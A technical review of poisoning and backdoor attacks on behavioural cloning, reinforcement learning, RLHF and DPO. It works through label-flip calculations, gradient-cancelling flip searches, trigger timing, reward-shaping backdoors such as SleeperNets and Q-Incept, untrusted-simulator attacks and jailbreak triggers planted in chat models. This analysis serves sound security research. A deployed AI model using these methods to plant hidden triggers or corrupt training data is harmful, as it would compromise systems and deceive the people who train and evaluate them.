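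No published experiment appears to train BC and IRL on the same poisoned demonstrations. Mohan and colleagues compared BC with a GAIL-style model, but they perturbed observations after training. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tests hidden triggers in BC, and its introduction presents it as the first study of dataset poisoning in imitation learning. Any claim that BC or IRL withstands malicious demonstrators better than the other therefore rests on derivations like those above.

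Behavioural cloning and IRL should suffer similar losses when both have plenty of data, fit it well, and start from the usual states. If an experimenter instead places the cars in states that only the attacker visited often, the clone should follow the attacker, while IRL should do so only if its features fail to connect those states with ones the expert knew well. With little data, the clone should reach such states without being placed there, so it should also do worse on ordinary runs. An IRL learner that practises in the environment can correct some of its drift, but practice will also reinforce whatever the poisoned reward favours.

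The outcome would also depend on the IRL method. GAIL matches occupancy measures, so a GAIL policy that fully succeeded on the poisoned grid would behave like the clone and enter the ditch on 85% of its visits to the bridge. With adversarial IRL, a false reward for the ditch could transfer to new environments along with the rest of the learned reward.

A fair test would include random demonstrations with the same share and similarity limit as the poisoned ones, and would train both a maximum-entropy policy and a reward-maximising policy on each inferred reward. With only one type of policy, researchers could easily mistake a planner's tendency to suppress or magnify the attack for a property of IRL.

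The grids are also very different from current uses of IRL. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a language model to reason from expert answers alone, using a critic that learns to distinguish the experts' answers from the model's. The critic learns its own features from the data, so a bound based on fixed features does not show how far a few poisoned answers would move it.

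## Corrupted preference labels in RLHF and direct preference optimisation

An attacker who flips preference labels can only change which recorded response wins, so the damage depends heavily on which labels they flip.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Suppose that 1,000 comparisons all set a safe response against a dangerous one, and judges prefer the safe one 90% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a reward gap of $\log(0.9/0.1)\approx2.2$. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the safe response keeps 80% of its wins and gains 20% of its losses:

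$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

The fitted gap shrinks to $\log(0.74/0.26)\approx1.05$, but the safe response still has the higher reward. In general, flipping a share $\eta$ of the labels at random turns a preference $p$ into

$$\tfrac12+(1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

The majority therefore survives any random flip rate below 50%. At exactly 50%, the labels contain no information.

Choosing which labels to flip gives an attacker little advantage over flipping at random if every comparison is about the same thing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labels favour the safe response. Flipping 200 of those 900 reduces the safe response's share to 70%, compared with about 74% if the 200 flips are random. To reverse the majority, the attacker would have to flip more than 400.

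Choosing which labels to flip helps an attacker much more when few comparisons cover the targeted subject. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a dangerous response, 18 of them favour the safe one, and the reward model has a separate weight for danger. Flipping nine of those 18 labels leaves 9 favouring the safe response and 11 favouring the dangerous one, which gives a reward gap of −0.2. Flipping 16, or 1.6% of the dataset, reverses the gap completely, from 2.2 to −2.2. Random flips at a rate of 20% would change about 4 of the 20 labels and would reverse the majority only about 0.3% of the time.

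An attacker who can only add comparisons needs more of them than one who can flip labels, because each flip removes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. In this example, tipping the majority takes 17 additions instead of 9 flips, and a complete reversal takes 160 instead of 16. However, an attacker who adds comparisons may also be able to write the responses being compared.

Ordinary users of a chat model could be in this position if the company trains on their feedback. They cannot change anyone else's votes, but they choose their own prompts, so they can concentrate on a subject few other people ask about. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes earlier work in which attackers act as ordinary users and put trigger words in their prompts to skew the preferences a company collects.

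### What one flip does to the gradient

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out which labels to flip when the learner uses log-linear DPO. In a log-linear policy, the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))$, where $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response. Each comparison $i$ then has a vector

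$$v_i=\beta\left[\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\right],$$

and the implicit reward gap between its two responses is $z_i=v_i^\top(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

With the original label, this comparison contributes $-\sigma(-z_i)\,v_i$ to the gradient of the DPO loss. With the flipped label, it contributes $+\sigma(z_i)\,v_i$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the flip changes the gradient by

$$\sigma(z_i)\,v_i+\sigma(-z_i)\,v_i=v_i,$$

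whatever the current weights are.

DPO's heavier weighting of wrongly ranked pairs doesn't by itself make confidently ranked pairs better targets for label flipping. When the policy already ranks a pair confidently and correctly, a flipped label has a large weight in the gradient, but the correct label it replaces had very little. When the policy is undecided, both labels have equal weight, and the total change from flipping is the same.

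Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the weights $\theta^\dagger$. They compute $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the clean loss at that point, and look for a set of flips $\mathcal F$ that cancels it:

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal F}v_i=-g^\dagger.$$

Yang and colleagues add a small penalty on the distance from the reference policy, so the loss has exactly one minimum. If the flips cancel the gradient at $\theta^\dagger$ exactly, training that finds the minimum ends at $\theta^\dagger$. If they cancel it only approximately, training ends nearby.

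In the 20 comparisons above, suppose the safe and dangerous responses differ by one unit in a single feature, set $\beta=1$, and ignore the penalty. The reference policy gives both responses equal probability, and the attacker wants the trained policy to favour the dangerous one by nine to one. This means moving $\theta$ to 2.2 below its reference value, where the clean gradient is $-18\times0.9+2\times0.1=-16$. Flipping a vote for the safe response adds 1, so the attack takes 16 flips, as before.

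A low $\beta$ can make this attack easier, because it lets a narrow majority of labels move the policy far from its reference. Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ also weakens each flip, so more flips may be needed to cancel a given $g^\dagger$, but $g^\dagger$ itself depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ in the example, each flip adds only 0.1, but the clean gradient at the same target shrinks to about −0.91, so about 9 flips are enough instead of 16.

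### Searching for the right flips

Finding the smallest set of flips is NP-hard, so Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods. The faster, greedy method repeatedly picks the comparison whose vector aligns most closely with the part of the gradient still to be cancelled, then subtracts that vector. The slower method allows each comparison to have any whole-number coefficient, penalises large coefficients, and uses standard algorithms for finding nearby points in a lattice. If the penalty is too high, the slower method chooses too few flips even when a successful attack exists.

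The greedy method measures alignment by its absolute value, so it can choose a comparison whose flip moves the gradient in exactly the wrong direction. Ignoring negative alignments should avoid this, because a flip can add $v_i$ but not subtract it.

For their main test, Yang and colleagues trained a log-linear DPO policy on 20,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from DistilBERT, a small language model. They defined the target as the result of flipping 7 comparisons picked at random from a set of 50. Both methods found all 7 flips, the greedy method in about 0.0001 seconds and the lattice method in 0.7 seconds. The retrained policy was 0.224 from the clean policy, while in related runs it was 0.012 from the target. If the distance is an average over prompts, as in Nika and colleagues' definition, 0.224 means about 11% of the probability moved from some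 responses to others.

These tests show that the search works, but they don't show that flipping a few labels can cause serious harm. The tests were set up so that a successful attack existed, that attack changed 14% of the labels, and the target was not chosen for being dangerous.

An attacker also does not need to find the exact planted flips. In a larger test with 401 comparisons and 10 planted flips, the greedy method made more mistakes when many of the comparisons had similar vectors. Yet even when the method picked some wrong flips, the final policies were about as close to the target. Similar comparisons are nearly interchangeable, so it may not matter to an attacker which ones they change. The closeness may also be partly because the policies in these small tests did not differ much.

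A group of flips also shifts the gradient further when their vectors are similar. A hundred flips with vectors of unit length can shift it by at most 10 if the vectors are all perpendicular, but by 100 if they all point in the same direction. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can reach a given target. But a dataset with many similar comparisons may also contain more honest labels for the attacker to overcome, so similarity does not necessarily reduce the number of flips an attack needs.

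The same calculation works for a reward model that is linear in its features. A flip shifts its gradient by $\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$, which is $v_i$ without the factor $\beta$. If RLHF and DPO use the same features and no extra penalties, the fitted reward weights equal $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. An RLHF policy trained to its optimum is then identical to the DPO policy, so the same flips would do the same damage to both.

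This is the strongest possible transfer between learning methods, but it depends on fixed features and perfect optimisation. In a neural network, a flipped label's effect on the gradient changes with the weights. An attacker can still make $\theta^\dagger$ a point where the gradient is zero, but training may end somewhere else. RLHF must also train the policy on the corrupted reward, and Yang and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the RL algorithm and the KL penalty.

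### A dishonest training platform

An attacker can choose which preference labels to flip by topic, without calculating gradients. Entezami and Naseh consider a company that wants to reduce hate speech and uploads its preference data to an RLHF platform. The platform may be malicious, or built on open-source software that someone has altered. It uses a classifier to find comparisons about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age, swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of them, and trains a reward model on the altered data.

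The table gives the accuracy of two reward models, in per cent, after the platform flipped different shares of the targeted labels.

| Reward model | None flipped | 25% | 50% | 75% | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 65.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 66.7 | 65.6 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

These small drops in overall accuracy could hide a complete reversal on the targeted topic. If a fifth of the test comparisons concerned hate speech and the attack cut accuracy on them from 66% to 34%, overall accuracy would fall by only about 6 points, close to the result for DistilBERT. A company that checked only overall accuracy might accept such a model. Mild damage across all topics could cause the same drop, so accuracy on the targeted comparisons alone would be a better measure of the attack.

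Entezami and Naseh then use the poisoned reward model to train a language model with the RL algorithm PPO. They report that the attack can steer the language model towards undesirable behaviour in the targeted areas.

This attacker needs a classifier and access to the whole dataset, but does not need to know the model's weights. A dishonest platform has that access, but it could also tamper directly with the reward model or the finished language model, so protecting the labels would not make it safe.

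### Flips chosen with the help of a trained model

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, tested targeted label flips on much larger models. They used 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness and three language models with about 7 billion weights each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They first trained a model with DPO on the clean data, then used it to calculate the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison. They flipped the labels with the largest gaps.

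In the log-linear case, this gap is $z_i$, which is large when $v_i$ is long and points in the direction that clean training moved the policy. Flipping the top-ranked comparisons therefore pushes hardest against what the policy learned. This would explain why the ranking works, even though a flip's effect on the gradient does not depend on the policy's confidence. It also suggests that the ranking is more useful to an attacker who wants to undo training in general than to one with a specific target policy.

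On Mistral, flipping 25% of the labels in this way did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random. Random flips at 50% remove all the information from the labels, so the chosen flips roughly cancelled the training. This could happen if 75% of the labels agree with what the model learned and the attacker flips 25% of all labels, choosing only ones that agree, so that exactly half still agree. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider such an attack impractical because it changes so much of the data.

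They also tried ranking comparisons by how far their gradients point along the average gradient. This worked better than choosing at random but worse than ranking by the reward gap. The average gradient approaches zero as training converges, so its direction may carry little information about what the policy has learned.

An attacker without the victim's weights could rank the comparisons with a surrogate model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Mistral's and Gemma's top 0.5% of comparisons had 22% in common, compared with 0.5% expected by chance, but Llama 2's had almost none in common with either. They did not report poisoning one model with label flips chosen using another. Such an attack might work better than the overlap suggests, because different comparisons can have similar effects.

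### Is DPO easier to poison than RLHF?

The two main comparisons of RLHF and DPO studied very different attacks, as the table shows, so their findings may not conflict, although they seem to. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison than training with PPO. Nika and colleagues find that when the attacker's target is far from the reference policy, DPO stays closer to that policy under attack than RLHF does.

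| | Nika and colleagues | Pathmanathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Adds comparisons with any features they need | Flips existing labels and adds a trigger to the prompts |
| What the attacker knows | The environment, the clean data, the learner and its reference policy | The clean data and the weights of a model trained on it |
| The attacker's aim | A particular policy | Harmful responses whenever the trigger appears |
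| Learner | Linear rewards and log-linear policies | Neural networks with about 7 billion weights |
| Type of evidence | Proofs | Training runs, partly compared with earlier work by others |

Pathmanathan and colleagues base their conclusion on a comparison between DPO, for which poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, and PPO, which needed at least 4%. Both figures are for attacks with a trigger, and the 4% comes from earlier work with random flips. When they tested DPO and PPO with 10% random poisoning, the results were similar.

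The 0.5% figure also holds only in part. After five passes through the data, Llama 2 had a GPT-4 harmfulness rating of 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% of labels selectively flipped, and 3.43 with 4% flipped at random. On Mistral and Gemma, selectively flipping 0.5% of labels caused only about half as much harm as randomly flipping 4%, as measured with a clean reward model.

Choosing to flip comparisons with large reward gaps greatly helped the attack on DPO but, in earlier work, did not help against PPO, which is better evidence of a difference between the two. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it makes RLHF more robust to such selected flips. The amount of training could also explain part of the difference. On Llama 2, selecting which 0.5% of the labels to flip had almost no advantage over flipping at random after two passes through the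 data, and most of the gain came later. A fair test would fit the reward model for as many passes as DPO and apply the same flips to both.

Nika and colleagues' result depends on a penalty in their version of each loss. In RLHF they add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the reward weights. In DPO they add $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$, which acts on the policy's weights instead. Their attacker adds many copies of essentially one comparison to overcome the penalty. Each copy has a limited effect, because once the model agrees with the comparison, further copies hardly pull on it. With no clean data, the number of copies needed is about

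$$\frac{\lambda\|w^\dagger\|^2}{0.28}\;\text{ for RLHF}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{0.28}\;\text{ for DPO}.$$

Here $w^\dagger$ is a set of reward weights that leads RLHF to the target policy.

Suppose the target policy is 10 units from the reference, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. If rewards and policies use the same features, the reward weights that produce this policy have length $0.1\times10=1$. The attack then needs 4 added comparisons against RLHF and 360 against DPO, both rounded up. The ratio is about $1/\beta^2=100$ because the same $\lambda$ restrains DPO much more strongly. Multiplying DPO's $\lambda$ by 0.01 would remove the difference. The original DPO loss has no $\lambda$ penalty, so this argument does not show that DPO is robust in ordinary use.

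The guarantee for DPO is weaker still with clean data, because the minimum number of added comparisons falls by one for every clean comparison and soon becomes negative. With $\lambda=1$ and a dataset as large as the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used, the minimum would be informative only for a target more than about 109 units away. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the target must be far away or the clean dataset small. Yang and colleagues read the same work as showing that an attacker needs to add comparisons in proportion to the clean data. But the proportional figures are upper bounds, so fewer comparisons might also be enough.

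The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither shows which method is safer in practice. In the idealised case without extra penalties, RLHF and DPO are equally vulnerable. Any real difference must come from the penalties, the amount of training, the network or the RL algorithm.

### What policy optimisation does to a corrupted reward

DPO trains its policy on recorded responses, but an RLHF policy generates new ones as it trains. If flipped labels have raised the reward for some kind of text, the RLHF policy can generate more extreme examples of it than any in the dataset.

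The KL penalty makes this search costly. Suppose the reference policy gives a dangerous response a probability of 0.1%, and the corrupted reward model scores it 1 unit above every alternative. At the optimum, its odds are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, its probability rises only to 0.7%, but with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 96%. The response becomes the most likely outcome when its extra reward exceeds roughly

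$$\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

This threshold is about $6.9\beta$ for a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples and $13.8\beta$ for one it produces once in a million. The penalty therefore protects against small reward errors on rare responses, but it offers little protection against large errors or against bad responses that the reference policy already gives often.

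Random label flips mostly shrink reward gaps, which has a similar effect to raising $\beta$, so they should leave the policy closer to the reference policy. This wastes some of the training, but it is less dangerous than teaching the policy to prefer bad responses.

Flips that reverse a reward gap have a different effect. The table gives the probability of the dangerous response under an RLHF policy at its optimum and under a behavioural clone of the preferred responses. It uses the same 20 comparisons between a safe and a dangerous response, with a reference policy that chooses each response half the time.

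| Flips | Votes for the dangerous response | Clone | RLHF, $\beta=1$ | RLHF, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 10% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 30% | 0.02% |
| 7 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 9 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 16 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 90% | Almost 100% |

With $\beta=1$, RLHF reproduces the vote shares, as the clone does. With $\beta=0.1$, it suppresses the attack while only a minority of votes favour the dangerous response and amplifies it once a majority do. DPO gives the same results as RLHF in this idealised case.

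This may explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower $\beta$ made poisoning with a trigger more effective. Honest comparisons almost never contain the trigger, so most of the labels on comparisons that do contain it come from the attacker. Without a trigger, a lower $\beta$ could help the defender as long as honest labels remain the majority.

### Is imitation safer because it has no reward model?

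One argument for preferring behavioural cloning is that it should be safer because it has no learned reward to exploit. Every learned reward has errors, and training a policy to maximise that reward favours behaviour that exploits them. This applies to RLHF, and to IRL when an engineer trains a policy on the inferred reward.

Bukharin and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this argument, showing that RL can find and exploit a reward model's errors even when no labels are poisoned. Behavioural cloning does not similarly reward a policy for finding strange responses.

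But poisoned data can also harm a policy without any such search, because a clone copies bad examples directly. In the table above, after 4 flips the clone gives the dangerous response 30% of the time, while the RLHF policy with $\beta=0.1$ almost never does. The earlier grid showed the same pattern for IRL. The clone copied a small amount of poison that did not affect the planner, but a slightly different attack changed the planner's route completely. Optimisation therefore makes the outcome more extreme, which helps the attacker only if they have reversed the reward.

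The DPO results also count against the argument. DPO never trains a policy against a separate reward model, so by this argument it should be closer to cloning than to RLHF in this respect, and harder to poison than PPO. Yet random label flips harmed PPO and DPO about equally, and the limited evidence on deliberately chosen flips suggests that DPO did worse. Removing the reward model prevents one kind of failure, but it does not reliably indicate how well a policy will withstand corrupted labels.

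## Hidden triggers planted through rewards, demonstrations and preferences

Poisoning without a trigger tends to be noticed because the trained policy behaves badly in ordinary use. A backdoor stays hidden because its trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, almost never appears until the attacker introduces it.

### Two aims

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, define a backdoor in RL by two aims. Let $\tilde s$ be the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^\dagger$ the action the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ the poisoned policy, and $\pi$ a policy trained in the same way on clean data. The attacker wants to

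$$\text{maximise}\;\;\mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi^{+}(a^\dagger\mid\tilde s)\right]\quad\text{and minimise}\quad\mathbb{E}_s\left|V_{\pi^{+}}(s)-V_{\pi}(s)\right|.$$

The first quantity is the success rate of the trigger. The second is the difference in expected return when there is no trigger.

An ordinary evaluation measures only how the system behaves without the trigger. If the trigger appeared by chance in one drive in a million, 10,000 test drives would have about a 1% chance of including it. More tests of the same kind hardly help, and a good score gives no evidence about whether a backdoor exists.

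The earlier formula for the attacker's weight in each state helps explain why a little data can be enough to plant a trigger. An honest expert never visits a state that contains the trigger, so for a clone that treats each state separately, the attacker's weight there is 100%, however small their share of the dataset. A neural network does not treat states separately, so it needs some number of examples to learn that the sticker matters more than the rest of the scene.

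### Demonstrations with a mark in the corner

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* tests this on Car Racing, a driving game in which the policy sees a 96-by-96-pixel colour image and chooses one of five actions. The demonstrator was a policy trained by RL. The attacker added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to the corner of some frames in which the demonstrator pressed the accelerator ("gas"), but did not change any recorded actions. This is called a clean-label attack, and checking the actions would not reveal it.

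The attacker marked 5% of the gas frames, which was 2.31% of the dataset.

| Patch | Average reward without the trigger | Chooses gas when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 31% |
| Red square | 839 | 96% |
| Fixed pattern of noise | 837 | 80% |

The 31% is a base rate, since an unpoisoned policy often accelerates anyway. If the trigger never stops the policy from accelerating, the red square switches about 95% of the policy's other actions to accelerating, and the noise pattern switches about 72%.

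It is a little surprising that this works. The demonstrator had a reason to accelerate in every marked frame, so the network could have learned from the road and ignored the patch. Perhaps the patch is the more reliable cue because it always appears with acceleration, while similar stretches of road sometimes appear with other actions.

Marking more frames eventually exposes the attack. The reward stayed near normal until the attacker had marked 70% to 80% of the gas frames, and it collapsed at 100%. The paper suggests unstable training as the cause. Another, simpler explanation for the collapse at 100% is that the clone has no example of accelerating without the patch, so it is unlikely to accelerate on an ordinary drive.

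### When to show the trigger

Making a car accelerate on a straight road does little harm. The same paper therefore gave the attacker 100 frames in which to show the trigger and compared two ways of choosing them. One picked frames at random. The other used the entropy of the policy's action probabilities,

$$H(s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

which is close to zero when a single action has nearly all the probability. The attacker showed the trigger when the entropy was below 0.005 and the preferred action was not gas. At that threshold the policy gives its preferred action a probability of at least 99.9%, so there is probably only one sensible thing to do, such as turning into a sharp bend.

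| Trigger | Reward, no attack | Random timing | Low-entropy timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Noise pattern | 858 | 842 | 577 |

The paper's conclusion describes these as states of high uncertainty, but the method selects states of low uncertainty. The attacker needs the policy's output probabilities, but not its weights or rewards.

Timing clearly matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The average of −4,732 over 100 drives has a standard error of 1,179, so a minority of disastrous drives may account for much of it. Random timing is also a weak comparison, because it uses some triggers on frames where the car would have accelerated anyway. Choosing at random among the remaining frames would show how much of the damage is due to low entropy. With the noise pattern, the low-entropy attack reduced the policy's reward by only about a third, so the attack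 does not always make the policy drive disastrously.

Vision-language-action models are the newest target. *BadVLA* (2025) proposes a backdoor attack on them, and *AttackVLA* (2025) evaluates existing perturbation and backdoor attacks on three widely used models, in simulation and on real robots. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) studies attacks designed with suppression of the backdoor in mind. A trigger for such a model could be an object, a phrase in the instruction or both, so a defender has more possibilities to check than if the trigger were always a patch in the corner of an image.

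### Why a fixed bonus can fail in reinforcement learning

An RL policy learns from the consequences of its actions, so an attacker has to make the target action look rewarding when the trigger is present, not just pair the two. Early attacks such as TrojDRL (2019) added the trigger to some observations and replaced the reward there with a fixed value, $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other.

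Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which this fails. At the start, the learner can take a good action, which leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, or the target action, which ends the episode with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good action is worth

$$\frac{0.9}{1-0.9}=9.$$

If $c$ is 1, the target action is worth 1 and the good action is worth $9-1=8$, so the learner ignores the trigger. The attacker needs $c$ to be more than 4.5, or more than 49.5 if the discount factor is 0.99.

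A large bonus can also reveal the attack by changing the policy's ordinary behaviour. The SleeperNets paper describes a task with a fast and a slow route to the same finish. The learner can collect a bonus whenever the trigger appears, so the slow route becomes the better one. If the trigger appeared in 1% of states and each appearance gave a bonus of 40, each extra step would add 0.4 to the reward on average.

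SleeperNets gets round both problems by adjusting the reward to the situation. In a triggered state, the attacker sets it to

$$\mathbb{1}[a=a^\dagger]-\gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action and 0 otherwise, and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. The subtracted term cancels everything that happens afterwards. In the example, the good action now gets a reward of −9 followed by a future worth 9, which makes 0, while the target action is worth 1. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier, so that the trigger does not change the value of the clean states before it.

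The attacker does not know $V$, so they wait for an episode to finish, estimate the values from the rewards that followed, and edit the record before the learner trains on it. This requires access to the machine running the training. In six tasks, including driving, stock trading and Atari games, the trigger worked 100% of the time and the policies kept at least 96.5% of the normal return on average. On a motorway-merging task, a version of TrojDRL succeeded only 57% of the time.

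### Keeping the rewards plausible

Poisoned rewards are easy to spot when they fall outside a task's normal range. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards from about −5 to +6. A program that flags out-of-range rewards would catch both attacks, and many RL systems already clip rewards. When rewards were clipped to the normal range and 0.3% of steps were poisoned, the success rate of SleeperNets fell to 56% on Q\*bert and 0% on Frogger.

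The inception attack changes the record of what the learner did. In the small example, the attacker finds an episode in which the learner took the good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The learner then trains on a record in which the target action led to future rewards worth 9. A permitted bonus of 1 raises the target action's value to 10, while the good action is still worth 9.

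Some earlier attacks forced the learner to take the target action during training. That does not help here, because the episode would end with no reward and the learner would be trained on that outcome. An inception attacker instead attributes another action's consequences to the target action.

The practical version, Q-Incept, trains its own value estimate to find steps where the learner did unusually well or badly. It achieved 100% success on five of seven tasks while poisoning at most 0.3% of steps. On a computer-network defence task, it reached 93% with 1% of steps poisoned, but less than 5% if the attacker did not alter the actions. Motorway merging was the hardest task, where it reached only 62% even with 10% poisoned. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the merging task's rewards are never negative, so the attacker cannot punish the learner for ignoring the trigger, and that a crash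 ends the episode at once.

Limits on rewards therefore protect a learner only as far as its record of actions is trustworthy. Rangi and colleagues found a similar result for poisoning without triggers, where an attacker who could change the learner's actions always succeeded.

### An untrusted simulator

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, study an attacker who can neither see nor alter the rewards. Many robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the engineer's own code calculates the reward. A dishonest developer of such a simulator can still change what the policy observes and what its actions do.

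The Daze attack works because acting at random is a bad strategy in nearly every task. The simulator occasionally shows the trigger. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator ignores that action and shows the true state, and the policy carries on as usual. If the policy does anything else, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step when it acts well and 0.2 when it acts at random. Eight random steps reduce its total reward by 6.4, so the target action is the best response to the trigger, and the policy learns to take it from the engineer's unaltered reward function.

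Daze succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on three simulated robots, with the trigger in 1% of steps. Performance without the trigger was close to normal, although one robot's return was 6% lower. The reward-based attacks did much worse on these robots, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous actions, so better adaptations might narrow the gap. The tests also used an artificial trigger, an extra input that served no other purpose.

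Two further tasks used depth-camera images, a more realistic input, and the success rates in simulation were 92% and 93%. The researchers then ran the policies on real robots. When the trigger appeared in one task, the robot drove into another robot at a crossing. In the other task, the robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. The paper describes this as the first RL backdoor to cause harmful behaviour on real hardware. It gives examples and speed recordings from the real robots, but no success rate.

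### Preferences and the second stage of RLHF

In RLHF, a backdoor has to persist through two stages of training. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful response as preferred. The aim is a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the word is present. They simulated the attack on the harmlessness comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues later used. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion weights.

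| Comparisons poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 |

About 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful response more often than not. But the chat models trained against it with PPO, which had 7 and 13 billion weights, became harmful only when about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, were poisoned.

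RLHF's resistance to poisoning seems to come from its second stage, policy training. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists poisoning because it has to tolerate disagreement between honest annotators, but that does not fit the first stage, where the reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful response higher in only 57.5% of cases, and a small extra reward may not overcome the KL penalty if the reference policy rarely produces such a response. Poisoning a larger share makes the reward model favour the harmful response more strongly and trains the policy on more prompts that contain the trigger.

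Rando and Tramèr's attack depends on engineers using the same prompts to train the reward model and to run RL, an assumption they call crucial. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during RL, and the corrupted part of the reward model would have little chance to affect the policy.

DPO has no such second stage, which may help explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues could plant a trigger with fewer, well-chosen comparisons. They also found that a trigger makes poisoning much easier, as randomly chosen comparisons with a trigger did more harm than carefully selected label flips without one.

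Rando and Tramèr's 2023 conclusion that RL made the backdoor generalise to new prompts now looks doubtful. They had found that supervised fine-tuning on poisoned data, without RL, did not produce a backdoor that worked on new prompts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used only supervised fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, and the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that were not in the training data. The harmful answers they trained on came from jailbroken models, so those answers probably complied more fully than the "preferred" responses in the older dataset, some of which may have been only slightly worse than the alternative.

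### The three families side by side

The figures in brackets are for unpoisoned training.

| Method | What the attacker alters | Share altered | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, red square | Images | 2.31% of frames | Target action 96% of the time (31%) | Reward 839 (841) |
| RL, SleeperNets, motorway merging | Observations and rewards | At most 0.5% of steps | Target action 100% | 99% of normal return |
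| RL, Q-Incept, Q\*bert | Observations, rewards and recorded actions | 0.1% of steps | Target action 100% | Score 17,749 (17,322) |
| RL, Daze, Hopper | Observations and the effects of actions | 1% of steps, plus 0.3% with random actions | Close to the target action 94% of the time | Return 2,322 (2,085) |
| RLHF, reward model | Prompts and labels | 0.5% of comparisons | Prefers the harmful response 57.5% of the time (26.7%) | Accuracy 74.5% (73.1%) |
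| RLHF, policy after PPO | Prompts and labels | About 5% of comparisons | Clearly more harmful responses | About as harmless as before |

In every row, the poisoned system passes the ordinary test. The shares do not show which family is easiest to attack, because the attackers have very different access. The BC attacker edits a file once, the SleeperNets and Q-Incept attackers operate inside the training machine, and the RLHF attacker is an annotator doing a normal job.

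The general idea carries over between families, but the methods have to change. In BC, the trigger and the action only need to appear together. In RL, the attacker also has to falsify the action's consequences, and in RLHF the corrupted preference has to be strong enough to change a second model. The BC attack and Q-Incept are the most similar, because both attach the trigger to moments when things went well.

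None of these papers plants a trigger through IRL. If the inferred reward depends only on hand-chosen features, such as miles of motorway, it cannot respond to a yellow sticker unless a feature records it. A reward network that takes camera images as input lacks this protection, and an attacker might plant a trigger in it much as Rando and Tramèr did in a reward model.

### Share or number?

Most papers report the poisoned share of the data, which suggests that a bigger dataset is safer. Souly and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish.

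The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents predicted success rather than their share of the text. The same held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

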